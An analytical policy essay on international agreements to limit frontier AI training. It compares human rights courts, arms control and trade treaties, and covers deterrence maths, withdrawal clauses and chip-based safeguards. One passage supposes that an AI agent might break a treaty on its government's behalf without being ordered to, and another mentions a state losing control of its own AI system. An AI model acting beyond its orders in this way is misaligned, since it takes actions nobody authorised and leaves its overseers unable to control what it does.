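The prisoner voting cases show how a court might give way. The court never withdrew its 2005 judgment against Britain, but it reduced the consequences to something Britain could accept. In 2012, after Britain had intervened in an Italian case to argue that the court should change its position, the Grand Chamber accepted Italy's ban on voting by people with longer sentences and stressed how much freedom states had to design their own rules. In 2014 and 2015 the court ruled for more than a thousand British prisoners but awarded them no money.

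The court may have been sensible not to insist on votes for most prisoners. Britain eventually made its small change and stayed in the system, and it might have left if the court had demanded more. The danger is that critics learn that pressure works. A state that complains loudly enough may get an easier judgment, while Norway gets no leniency for its good record.

Pressure does not always sway the court. It kept ruling against Russia throughout the years when Russia was threatening to leave, and it has kept ruling against Türkiye over Kavala. Stiansen and Voeten would explain this by saying that the court has more to lose from angering states whose support it needs. Judges expected little from Russia by then, so a Russian threat mattered less to them than a British one.

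### An AI council that cannot lose a member

An AI agreement could provide, as the human rights treaties do, that leaving does not cancel the duties a state had while it was a member. A state that trained a forbidden model and then left would still have to answer for that model, but a training run it started after leaving would not breach the agreement. Such a clause suits human rights courts, which spend most of their time on repairing harm already done. It would do much less for an agreement whose main purpose is to prevent future harm.

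The returns of Greece and Peru, and Duterte's arrest, also took between 18 months and six years, and each depended on domestic events whose timing outsiders could not control. A new government can release a prisoner or pay an old debt with interest, but it may not be able to undo the training of a dangerous model, especially if others have copied it.

The MIRI draft would be unusually vulnerable to threats of exit. The Council of Europe made a large concession in 2019 to avoid losing Russia, even though it was able to carry on with 46 members when it later did lose Russia. The MIRI agreement would be built on an Executive Council of the United States and China, and it would be worth little to either country if the other left. Any serious accusation against one of them would therefore put the whole agreement at risk.

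The effect would probably appear well before a vote. The Director-General, whom the two governments appoint and can dismiss, might accept a weak explanation for an unregistered building, or estimate that a suspicious run had fallen just below the threshold. Inspectors might decide not to ask questions. All of this could happen without an explicit threat, and outsiders would struggle to detect it. Researchers could look for restraint at the Strasbourg court because it publishes its judgments and dissents, but many of an AI council's findings would be secret.

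Threatening to leave an AI agreement would also be risky for the state making the threat. If the United States left, China would be free to train AI without limits as well. That risk should make both powers hesitate, though it would restrain them least when one believed it was so far ahead that it had little to fear from the other's training. Britain faces no similar risk in leaving the Strasbourg court, since its departure would not free France to do anything Britain fears.

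## How far the comparison with AI agreements holds

Human rights courts' records are most useful for predicting what happens inside a country after a ruling, such as which laws parliament blocks and how long a reform takes. They are much less useful for predicting how other countries would respond to a breach, because those countries rarely lose anything when a foreign government mistreats its own people. A government that secretly trained a forbidden AI model could endanger every other country, so the others would have more reason to punish it. But that government might also have more to gain from cheating than any state that defies a human rights court.

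### Two explanations of why states keep their treaties

Lawyers and political scientists disagree about whether treaties need penalties. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally mean to keep their promises. They reason that governments spend years negotiating treaties, need not sign those that conflict with their interests, and employ officials who follow rules by habit. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove this assumption, partly because it is unclear how to count compliance. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia.

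Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes consider deliberate defiance of treaties rare. In their view, most breaches happen because a treaty is unclear, a government lacks the staff or money to carry it out, or social and economic change takes time. They describe human rights treaties as an extreme case of delay, though they concede that some states joined without seriously intending to comply. Political scientists call this view the managerial theory because its remedies are clearer rules, technical help and open reporting.

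Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is usually high but think this proves little. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She hears few mistakes at concerts there or in a district that made no cuts, but the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. States can likewise choose treaties that require little of them, and then comply without any threat of punishment.

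Their enforcement theory depends on a treaty's depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They model two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement, and that punish cheating by suspending the agreement. The threat of suspension for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, but even the threat of permanent suspension is not enough if the treaty cuts them by more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as a treaty gets deeper. Some agreements would therefore benefit both sides but be too deep for the threat of suspension to enforce.

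Each theory explains part of the human rights record. Romania closed many old cases after it put more money into coordination, as the managerial theory would predict. In the Mammadov case, Azerbaijan knew exactly what the Strasbourg court wanted and could have released the prisoner at any time.

The managerial explanations would probably account for fewer breaches of an AI limit. A threshold of 10^24 operations is clear, and a government that can build a giant data centre can also monitor one. Chayes and Chayes note that even a poor state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Controlling private companies is harder. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where export controls were presumably among the strictest. Some AI breaches would therefore be honest failures of regulation, although very large training runs are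 unlikely to happen by accident.

Governments could still argue about what the limit covered. In the 1980s, the US Defense Department set up a legal unit to check its missile defence tests against the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union. The unit applied its rules conscientiously, but the rules were secret, and some tests passed because of design details that outsiders could not necessarily observe. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis. A government that divided one training run into several parts and privately decided that each was below the threshold would be asking other governments for similar trust.

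### Why other governments would care more

*Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* compares how several kinds of treaty hold states to account. Governments exchange concessions in trade agreements, so each has a reason to complain when another withdraws one. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange. When Azerbaijan jails a journalist, Norway loses nothing it bargained for, and jailing its own journalists would hardly put pressure on Azerbaijan.

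An AI limit would be reciprocal, since each state would hold back on the understanding that the others did too. This should make foreign governments much more willing to act against a breach, but some responses would increase the danger. If China exceeded the limit and the United States retaliated by lifting its own, China would lose the benefit of American restraint, but the world would have two unrestricted AI programmes instead of one. Sanctions or a cut in chip supplies would punish the violator without adding to the danger.

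Even military rivals don't always respond to a breach when they have reason to. The Soviet Union built an early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although the ABM Treaty allowed such radars only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The United States complained for years and tied progress on future arms agreements to a solution. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The United States never seriously considered leaving the treaty. Chayes and Chayes explain that the radar did not threaten the treaty's basic bargain that neither side would deploy a missile defence system.

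An earlier case, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, is less reassuring. It allowed the United States to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the two it built were nearly 36,000 tons each. Japan's violations were more serious and often secret. Downs and colleagues cite the historian Robert Kaufman, who argues that the Americans missed most of Japan's violations and that domestic politics discouraged them from responding to some of those they knew about.

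Governments seem prepared to overlook breaches they consider tolerable, such as the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. They might react far more strongly to a large AI breach, but they would have to recognise in time that it was more serious.

### Secret breaches and missing victims

Human rights courts get much of their information free, because victims know what happened to them and who did it. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, asks whether the victims of a breach can detect it, and whether their own government will take up their complaint. The answers suggest who will do the monitoring:

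- *Human rights:* Victims notice the abuse, but their own government committed it, so campaigners have to bring it to international attention.
- *Trade:* Exporters notice a foreign barrier, and their government usually wants to complain on their behalf.
- *Nuclear weapons:* The victims are other states. They want to act but usually can't see the breach, so they pay for international inspectors.

AI training resembles nuclear weapons development in that it can be kept secret and threatens other states. Secrecy makes breaches harder to find, but the threat makes other states more willing to fund inspections than they are in human rights. Inspections might still fail, because secret programmes can last a long time, and South Africa kept twenty years of nuclear activity largely out of public view. Dai warns against copying monitoring arrangements between treaties with different incentives. On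 that reasoning, an AI agreement would gain little from the individual complaints on which the European Court of Human Rights depends.

Inspecting how a state uses its AI could also expose secrets, which prison visits rarely do. *Treaty-Following AI* describes this trade-off between transparency and security, which has undermined arms control agreements before. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could make it harder to know who was responsible for a breach. An agent might breach a treaty to help its government without being ordered to, and foreign governments could not easily tell whether anyone had given an order. An agent loyal only to its government would also be less likely than a human official to refuse an illegal order or leak it to the press.

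The paper's solution is to build agents that refuse instructions that would break a chosen treaty. These agents could reduce the need for intrusive inspections, but only if other governments could confirm that a state was not also running agents without the restriction.

The AI industry's dependence on specialised chips makes violations easier to detect. Scholefield and colleagues cite a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" because it is a physical resource with a concentrated supply chain. The history of oil tanker regulation shows how much easier detection can improve compliance. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then began requiring tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could check, and compliance became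 almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive.

A port could detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues emphasise this penalty in reply to managerial theorists, who attribute compliance to greater transparency. The two explanations are compatible, since missing tanks were easy to see and this made it possible for ports to detain ships. Registering and inspecting chips would apply the same idea to AI by regulating the equipment as well as what people do with it.

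However, tankers have to enter foreign ports, while a country that makes its own chips can use them at home. The advantage may also shrink as developers need less computing power to reach the same ability. Downs and colleagues noted in 1996 that agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons were under strain because the weapons had become relatively cheaper.

### Acting before the damage

Human rights courts mostly repair harm that has already happened, whereas an AI limit has to prevent harm. Chayes and Chayes mention a standard that fits prevention better. Officials under President Carter said the United States should be able to detect significant cheating on arms control in time to respond effectively. Detecting a breach too late would fail that standard, even if the evidence was perfect.

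The time available to respond to a violation of an AI agreement could be short. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The fastest-built frontier AI data centre took around four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt site would take twelve. A violator could therefore change its position considerably in less than a year, whereas a typical leading European case takes an estimated 4.5 years.

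### How large the penalty would have to be

Downs and colleagues argue that a punishment deters if it costs the violator at least as much as the breach could gain it. The punishment need not resemble the breach or match the harm to other countries. Adding the chance of detection and the delay before the penalty gives a simple deterrence condition:

p × d^t × S > G

Here *p* is the chance of detection, *d* is the yearly discount factor, *t* is the delay in years, *S* is the harm the penalty does to the violator, and *G* is the violator's gain from cheating. The discount factor measures how much a government cares about the future. At 0.9, a penalty one year away counts 10% less in its decision than the same penalty today.

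The examples below use *d* = 0.9 and mainly *p* = 0.8. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for an AI agreement. The two longer delays are the estimated medians for European leading cases overall and for those under enhanced supervision. These medians measure the time until a case is closed, so they are only a stand-in for the time before a penalty would affect a cheating government.

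| Delay before the penalty | Weight of the penalty today (d^t) | Smallest deterrent penalty if p = 0.8 | Smallest deterrent penalty if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.25 times the gain | 2.5 times the gain |
| 4.5 years | 0.62 | About 2 times the gain | About 4 times the gain |
| 9.6 years | 0.36 | About 3.4 times the gain | About 6.9 times the gain |

For the middle row, 0.9^4.5 is about 0.62. Multiplying by 0.8 gives about 0.50, so the penalty must be more than twice the gain. A leader who expected to lose power soon might care much less about the future. With *d* = 0.7 and *p* = 0.8, the penalty would have to exceed about 6 times the gain if it came after 4.5 years, and about 38 times if it came after 9.6.

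The condition also assumes that other governments always punish a detected violator. If they had only an even chance of agreeing on sanctions, every figure in the last two columns of the table would double. The violator's gain might also grow while they argued, because it could keep using the model or train a better one.

On the other hand, the condition assumes that the violator keeps the whole gain even when caught. If inspectors caught every detected run early enough to stop it, the violator would gain only in the 20% of cases they missed. The condition would then be 0.8 × S > 0.2 × G, so an immediate penalty of just over a quarter of the gain would be enough, rather than one of just over 1.25 times the gain. This supports an argument that Downs and colleagues quote from Chayes and Chayes, that likely discovery can deter a violation by reducing its expected benefits, regardless of the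 prospect of sanctions. For AI, early detection might therefore be worth more than a harsher penalty.

### When a breach puts the violator out of reach

The condition assumes that other states can always impose the penalty. A powerful enough AI system might change that. If it made a country much richer without foreign trade, sanctions would do little harm. If it gave the country a decisive military advantage, other governments might not dare to impose them.

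This possibility adds another factor, *q*, the share of the penalty's original force that remains when it arrives:

p × d^t × q × S > G

With the same illustrative inputs and a delay of 4.5 years, the penalty on paper has to be about 4 times the gain if *q* is 0.5, and about 20 times if *q* is 0.1. If the breach makes the violator immune, *q* is zero and so is the left side, so no penalty is large enough. Even certain detection then doesn't help unless it comes before the violator becomes immune.

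A milder version of this problem could weaken an AI agreement between great powers from the start. Finke assumes that the parties cannot shut down one another's AI, and concludes that a breach would mainly damage the reputation of the state that committed it. A good reputation matters most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, which he considers uncertain. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a similar problem with promises to share the benefits of AI. The poorer partner could lose any means of enforcing the promise as the gap in power widened.

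No defeat in Strasbourg has ever offered a state anything comparable. Britain did not become harder to punish by refusing prisoners the vote.

Still, nobody knows whether an AI system could make a country immune. Rivals with nuclear weapons might remain dangerous even to a very advanced state. The violator might also lose control of the system it had built. *G* would then be negative, and a government that understood this would not need deterring. Most of the risk would come from governments that thought they could get close to a dangerous system and stop in time. A shared belief among governments that this was impossible might do more for compliance than any penalty in the treaty.

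### Which states join, and what they agree to

The compliance records of human rights courts come from states that chose to join the courts, and some of those states might have behaved much the same without one. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) examines this problem using an International Monetary Fund commitment not to restrict certain foreign payments. States may keep such a commitment because it binds them, or because the conditions that led them to sign also make compliance easy.

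*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replies that a treaty can attract states that already intend to comply and still influence them after they join. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show how much of the good behaviour the treaty caused, and the two papers also disagree about how to measure that statistically.

The European record probably overstates how well states would comply with an AI agreement, because the states it covers are not representative. Most members of the Council of Europe wanted to belong to a group of democracies, and membership gave them a reason to comply. The record does not include the United States or China, the two states an AI agreement would most need.

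Another selection effect makes the European record look worse than states' general behaviour. Court compliance statistics cover only cases that states have lost, so they leave out all the duties that states carry out without a lawsuit. Using these statistics to estimate how often states would comply with an AI limit would give too low a figure, but they are still relevant to what might happen after a state broke the limit.

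States also choose the content of their treaties, which makes the arms control record hard to interpret. Good compliance is not very impressive when the limits require little change. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in 1972, froze American and Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles at roughly their existing level. The second, signed in 1979, left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%.

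An AI agreement could have perfect compliance for the same reason if it banned only training runs larger than anyone planned. The MIRI draft's ban on training above 10^24 operations would require much more change, because developers had already passed that level when the ban was proposed. High compliance with a weaker AI treaty would be little evidence of whether states would obey the MIRI draft.

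Downs and colleagues suggest that states can sometimes agree on deeper limits by excluding states that would often need to break them. This might work for trade or pollution, but an AI agreement that excluded a country able to build the most advanced models would leave the most dangerous projects free to continue.

### Choosing between arms control and trade

The table compares the three existing kinds of agreement with the proposed limits on AI.

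| | Human rights | Trade | Arms control | AI limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main victims of a breach | People in the offending state | Foreign companies and their workers | Other states | Other states, possibly everyone |
| Likeliest to notice | Victims and campaigners | Exporters | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers |
| Retaliation in kind | Pointless | Tariffs, which cost both sides | Building more weapons | Unrestricted training, which adds to the danger |
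| Effect of complying late | Helps, but cannot undo the abuse | Reopens the market, but rarely repays past losses | Can remove the weapons | May come too late once copies exist |

Arms control is the best overall comparison because breaches harm other states, are secret, and can be dangerous if detected late. But AI has far more commercial uses than missiles, so governments would give up more by limiting it. The deepest nuclear cuts are also hard to use as evidence. The 1991 START treaty cut warheads by about 40%, but the Soviet Union collapsed that year, and Downs and colleagues doubt whether the cuts show what states would accept in normal conditions.

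Trade agreements are a better guide than human rights courts to how penalties might work in an AI agreement. Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, and the trade system used sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization made approval of rulings automatic unless every member objected. Downs and colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted the organization's more demanding rules without stronger enforcement. The MIRI draft would probably give the United States and China a veto like the one that losing governments had before 1995.

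American and Chinese responses to trade rulings also show that large countries can change policy under a credible threat. But winning a trade dispute is worth far less than a lasting military advantage, and a tariff that persuades a government to drop steel protection might not persuade it to give up a powerful AI model.

Human rights courts remain the best source of evidence on how countries handle the slower domestic work, such as passing the laws and funding the agencies that an AI agreement would need. They also have unusually detailed records of what governments do after losing a case, whereas arms control disputes often end in private negotiations.

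## What withdrawal terms and safeguards an AI agreement would need

A notice period protects the remaining members only if the leaving state keeps to the limits until the period ends. Russia stopped dealing with the Committee of Ministers six months before the European Convention ceased to apply to it, and a government that wanted a head start in AI would have more to gain from ending its cooperation early. Safeguards that work without the leaving state's help, such as other countries' control of the chip supply, are more promising, though the strongest of them still need years of engineering.

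### Twelve months or four

The MIRI draft has no end date. A party may withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, a phrase from Cold War arms treaties. Scher and colleagues add a condition that goes further than the earlier withdrawal clauses they looked at. During the notice period, the state must, under supervision, either make its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment permanently inoperable or send them to a place abroad that the Executive Council approves. The state would then leave without the means to train a dangerous model, and would still face protective actions if it tried.

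It is a lot to ask a superpower to give up its chips when it leaves the agreement. The Council decides by consensus, so if the United States were leaving, it and China would have to agree on where the American chips went. If they couldn't agree, the United States would have to destroy them.

Finke proposes an agreement that lasts five years, during which a new organisation works out the conditions under which it would be safe to relax the limits. If the members can't agree on those conditions in time, they can extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member can leave sooner on four months' notice, again by citing extraordinary events.

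He arrives at four months by imagining why a member would want to leave. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement that had been far behind has obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and has started building a data centre for them. Construction can take as little as four months, so the outsider could finish the data centre and overtake a member that had to wait a year to leave. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a 2010 study by Koremenos and Nau.

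If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't withdraw from a treaty that has no such clause, but it can still leave if all the other parties consent. In rare cases it can also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider's unexpected rise might qualify.

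A long notice period gives the remaining members time to investigate, negotiate and prepare sanctions, but it also delays a frightened member's response to an outsider. The two proposals differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about outsiders. Finke assumes that members can neither prevent nor predict an outsider's build-up. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to recruit most other countries and suppress dangerous projects in the rest, so members would seldom need to withdraw out of fear.

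Finke accepts that large-scale monitoring of chips might remove the problem that worries him. An agreement that tracked chips well could therefore require the longer notice. It could also give a worried member an alternative to leaving, since the Council could raise the training limit for everyone while it dealt with the outsider.

Any notice period probably becomes less valuable the longer a pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country that has paused and a follower six months behind it. If the follower secretly resumed at full speed on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped. This is twice its original lag because it makes most of its early progress by absorbing the leader's ideas and has fewer left to absorb as it catches up. If it resumed two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months, because the model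 assumes that computing capacity keeps doubling every six months.

If the follower announced its exit at that two-year mark and waited out a 12-month notice period before resuming, the others would have at most about 18 months before it caught up. With a four-month notice period, they would have at most about ten months. If the follower ignored the notice period and resumed at once, they would have 5.7 months under either treaty. Gan's inputs are illustrative, and the MIRI draft's ban on research into better chips should slow the growth in computing. But if the leader left instead, it would not need to catch up.

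### How states have left arms control treaties

The United States waited out the required six months' notice when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It gave notice in December 2001, having already postponed some missile defence tests to stay within the treaty's limits. In May 2002 it signed a short treaty with Russia on cutting nuclear warheads. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lapsed on 13 June, and two days later construction began on interceptor silos in Alaska. Russia responded by abandoning another arms treaty, START II.

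The notice period was long enough in that case, partly because the technology was slow to deploy. The first interceptor did not go into its silo until 2004, so Russia lost very little by having only six months' notice.

The recent withdrawals from the landmine ban are closer to Finke's scenario. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave six months' notice in the summer of 2025, and all had left by the end of February 2026. They feared Russia, which had never joined the ban. They were able to wait out the notice period because Russia was not attacking them.

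If a state is at war when its notice of withdrawal from the landmine convention runs out, it remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention rather than withdrawing, although the text has no provision for suspension. The wartime rule did not stop a government that believed its survival was at stake from setting the convention aside, and a government that feared a rival's AI might think its own survival was at stake too.

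North Korea's case shows both what a notice period can achieve and how easily a state can evade it. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires three months' notice of withdrawal, not the six that Finke gives. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, after talks with the United States. The notice period allowed time for these talks, which kept the country in the treaty for almost another decade.

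North Korea expelled international inspectors in December 2002. The next month it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the following day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the Security Council then imposed sanctions. Many governments still don't recognise the withdrawal and consider North Korea a member in breach of the treaty, but it has kept its weapons.

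In an essay about countries outside its proposed agreement, MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea as a good example of how to handle a state that defies such a norm. Scher and colleagues, who belong to the same team, give a more accurate account, conceding that the sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, ended without either country using its withdrawal clause. In February 2023 Russia said it was suspending its participation and alleged American violations. It promised to respect the limits on warheads but allowed no more inspections and shared no more data. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had already used, and it expired in February 2026.

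This history counts against a fixed term. An agreement with an end date can collapse without any government taking the blame for leaving, and the date may fall when the members are least able to agree on a successor. Finke acknowledges that AI developers who expected no renewal would spend the last months preparing to expand. New START also suggests that any AI agreement should treat a state's suspension of inspections as notice of withdrawal, so that the other members can respond at once.

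Finke's argument for omitting a withdrawal clause relies partly on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which states could not leave for about 14 years and then only with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, as early as it usefully could, and worked on designs for the largest battleships ever built while it waited. Several parties had also broken the limits during the period when they could not leave, so the ban on withdrawal kept them in the treaty but did not make them comply.

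### If cooperation stops on the first day

The table applies the hardest test to each clause: a state that stops cooperating on the day it announces its exit, or before.

| Clause | Does it still work? | What the other members have left |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of 4 or 12 months | No | A warning, if the state announces its exit at all |
| Surrender or disabling of chips | No | An early sign that the state wants to keep its capacity |
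| Continued exposure to protective actions | Perhaps, against a weak state | Very little against a nuclear power |
| Fixed five-year term | Yes, but it frees everyone | A date they can plan for |
| No withdrawal clause | No | A legal argument that the exit is a breach |

A refusal to surrender chips would be hard to interpret. A state planning to race would refuse, but so would a state leaving because it feared an outsider, since it would want its chips more than ever.

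The time available could be short. Ten thousand H100 chips perform about 10^19 operations a second at the chip speed Scher and colleagues use for their cluster limit. A state that kept that many chips could complete a training run of 10^24 operations, the draft's legal limit, in about 28 hours. A run a hundred times larger would take just under four months, which is Finke's entire notice period.

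### Safeguards that others control

A safeguard can work on the first day of a withdrawal only if it is already in place and someone other than the leaving state controls it. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware on a scale from deployable to speculative. The readiness levels of the first three safeguards below are based on those ratings.

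| Safeguard | Readiness in 2026 | Who would hold the power |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off the chip supply | Already in use as export controls | The few countries that make chips and chipmaking machines |
| Chip licences that lapse | Needs research and development | Whoever must sign the licences |
| Mutual shut-off switches | Needs research and development; politically speculative | The rival power |
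| Data centres in third countries | Needs no new technology, but would take a lot of building | The host government |
| Benefits for members only | Cloud companies can already refuse customers | Member governments and their cloud companies |

### Cutting off the chip supply

If the suppliers of advanced AI chips stopped selling to a state that left the agreement, it could not easily go elsewhere, because very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of these chips and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Two Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the specialised memory the chips need. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories make the main processors, though he called this speculative.

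A supply ban would not remove the chips a state already has. MIRI points out that these wear out and become obsolete, so the state's capacity would shrink, but this would take years. A ban would therefore do little to stop the 28-hour training run, but it would do more to stop the state from building a large lead.

The safeguard will weaken if the target learns to make its own chips. China, one of the two states that matter most, is trying to do so, and Ansari found that assessments of its progress range from "generations behind" in key equipment to chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. In one game-theoretic model in the same review, very strict controls can backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation. For now, the other states would see the change coming, because a chip industry takes years to build and its factories are hard to hide.

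*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that a determined state can always build last year's model by itself, since a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 costs single-digit millions to replicate in 2026. That state stays a year behind in a race, but it catches up if an agreement has frozen the frontier. Chip controls that are strong enough to preserve a lead may therefore be too weak to protect a pause.

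The United States is also harder to cut off than China. No country has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips, so in principle Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could restrict supplies to the United States if it left the agreement. But all three depend on American protection or trade, so it is hard to imagine them doing this. Aarne and Petrie suggest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that governments could spread chip production out so that no state or bloc could make advanced chips alone. This would make the United States and China more equally vulnerable to being cut off, but both are spending heavily to become self-sufficient.

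### Licences that lapse

Other countries can't rely on sending a leaving state's chips a signal to stop, because the state could disconnect the chips from the internet and shield the building. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore reverses the arrangement, so that a chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission:

1. The manufacturer builds thousands of small security circuits into each chip, and each one controls some operation the chip can't do without.
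2. A circuit generates a random number and sends it to the authority that issues licences.
3. The authority signs that number with a secret key and returns it. An old licence won't work, because the number is new each time.
4. The circuit checks the signature and adds to an allowance, which falls with every operation the chip performs.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit blocks its operation and the chip stops working properly.

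Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic beside them, then repeat the work on every chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an alternative, a single guard processor sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip. This design is easier to harden, but an attacker would have only a single safeguard to defeat on each chip.

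Petrie suggests that licences should last for days, so that a broken cable doesn't shut down legitimate users. But a state with 10,000 chips could finish a training run at the legal limit in the time left on its licence. Licences that lasted a few hours would prevent this, but they would make every network fault an emergency.

None of these controls are ready. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop them, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. The total of five and a half to eight years is longer than Finke's agreement would last. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives shorter estimates, of one to three years for secure cryptography on chips and one to five for tamper-evident chips, but these cover only parts of the system. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues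 (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, make licensing part of a global "pause button" but concede that the hardware isn't ready to deploy. Existing chips would have no such locks, or weaker ones added through software.

Ansari argues that the locks don't need to be unbreakable, because a government could open and rewire individual chips in a laboratory but could hardly do this to thousands of them, and inspectors would find the traces. This is reasonable while the state is a member. Once it has expelled the inspectors, evidence of tampering is of little use, and the locks have to withstand tampering without the help of inspections. A backdoor that the state had hidden in the design years earlier would be worse, because it could unlock every chip at once.

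The outcome then depends on who must sign a licence. Aarne and Petrie would require all the major powers to approve any change to the rules built into the chips, and each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months. If the powers could not agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones, so that no single government could use its veto over the world's chips as leverage.

Requiring a majority to sign each licence works only with three or more signatories. The MIRI draft's Council has two members, so a licence would need either one signature or both. If one is enough, the United States could license its own chips while withdrawing, which would make the safeguard worthless. If both are needed, either country could shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. A workable system would need more signatories, and the two powers would have to accept that the others could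 outvote them.

Abuse is a serious danger, because a group of governments could withhold licences to win a trade dispute or write rules that hobbled a competitor's chips. Aarne and Petrie reply that requiring consensus for new rules would block most such schemes, and that the locks should go only into specialised AI chips, never into personal devices. They would also guarantee that small clusters could run anything and that some approved uses could never lose their permission. These guarantees would let a hospital keep using its AI system during a diplomatic crisis, but Aarne and Petrie expect them to be very difficult to build into early versions.

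Aarne and Petrie also describe how the locks could favour a cheat. A state could secretly learn to unlock its own chips, then leave and refuse to sign anyone else's licences. The locks would then restrain the loyal members but not the state that had left. Partly for this reason, they think an agreement based only on verification might be more stable, since the other members could respond in kind as soon as they detected a breach. But responding in kind means resuming the race that the agreement exists to prevent. Locks with majority extension still seem better to me, provided enough signatories remain to extend them.

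Despite the locks, a country with its own chip industry could leave the agreement and go back to making unlocked chips, but it would have to build up a new stock while its old one stopped working. This would give the other states months or years of warning, even if the leaving state did not honour the notice period.

### Mutual shut-off switches

Scher and colleagues mention a cruder option that they left out of their draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's large clusters that would let either side permanently disable the other's chips.

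A switch that waits for a signal has the weakness Petrie describes, because the host could cut the connection before announcing its exit. A switch that triggers when it loses contact would solve this, but an accident could then destroy a data centre that cost close to $40 billion. A lapsed licence also disables the data centre without needing a signal, and it is reversible.

Permanent switches would also be tempting to use in a crisis. A government that expected a war might want to disable its rival's AI first, and the rival would know this. Defenders of mutual vetoes over computing compare them to nuclear deterrence, but with far less destructive consequences. They argue that a country falling behind in AI would have less reason to attack if it could switch off the leader's AI. That might be true of a temporary veto, but I find it much less convincing for a switch that can be used only once,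 since each side would fear losing the chance to use it.

### Data centres in third countries

If each member kept its largest clusters in another country, the host government could seize or disable them when that member left. Other states can reach a country's property abroad much more easily than its property at home, as the freezing of Russia's reserves showed. This arrangement would require new buildings, at roughly the price per gigawatt given above, but no new technology.

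The host would then control the chips, and might keep them for itself or give in to a superpower's threats. Splitting the clusters among several hosts would reduce both risks. Getting Washington and Beijing to agree would be harder, because neither is likely to put computers it regards as vital to its security on foreign soil. They might accept one shared facility abroad for the largest permitted training runs if ordinary AI services stayed at home. This would protect the other parties only if the chips at home were too few or too restricted for a forbidden run.

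### Benefits for members

MIRI wants to give countries an incentive to join. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for useful, permitted applications, and poorer countries would get technical help and a discount on monitoring costs. Countries outside the coalition would lose access to advanced chips. Members would also ban imports of outsiders' AI services, which might otherwise undercut companies that followed the rules.

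A government that left would lose these benefits without a new vote, as with the trade certificates that Trager and colleagues propose. The benefits would also reduce the number of countries outside the agreement, which matters because members have to pay to monitor each one, and their own companies could move banned research there. Even a few researchers who emigrated could greatly help a small programme. The draft therefore forbids members and their citizens to assist banned research anywhere.

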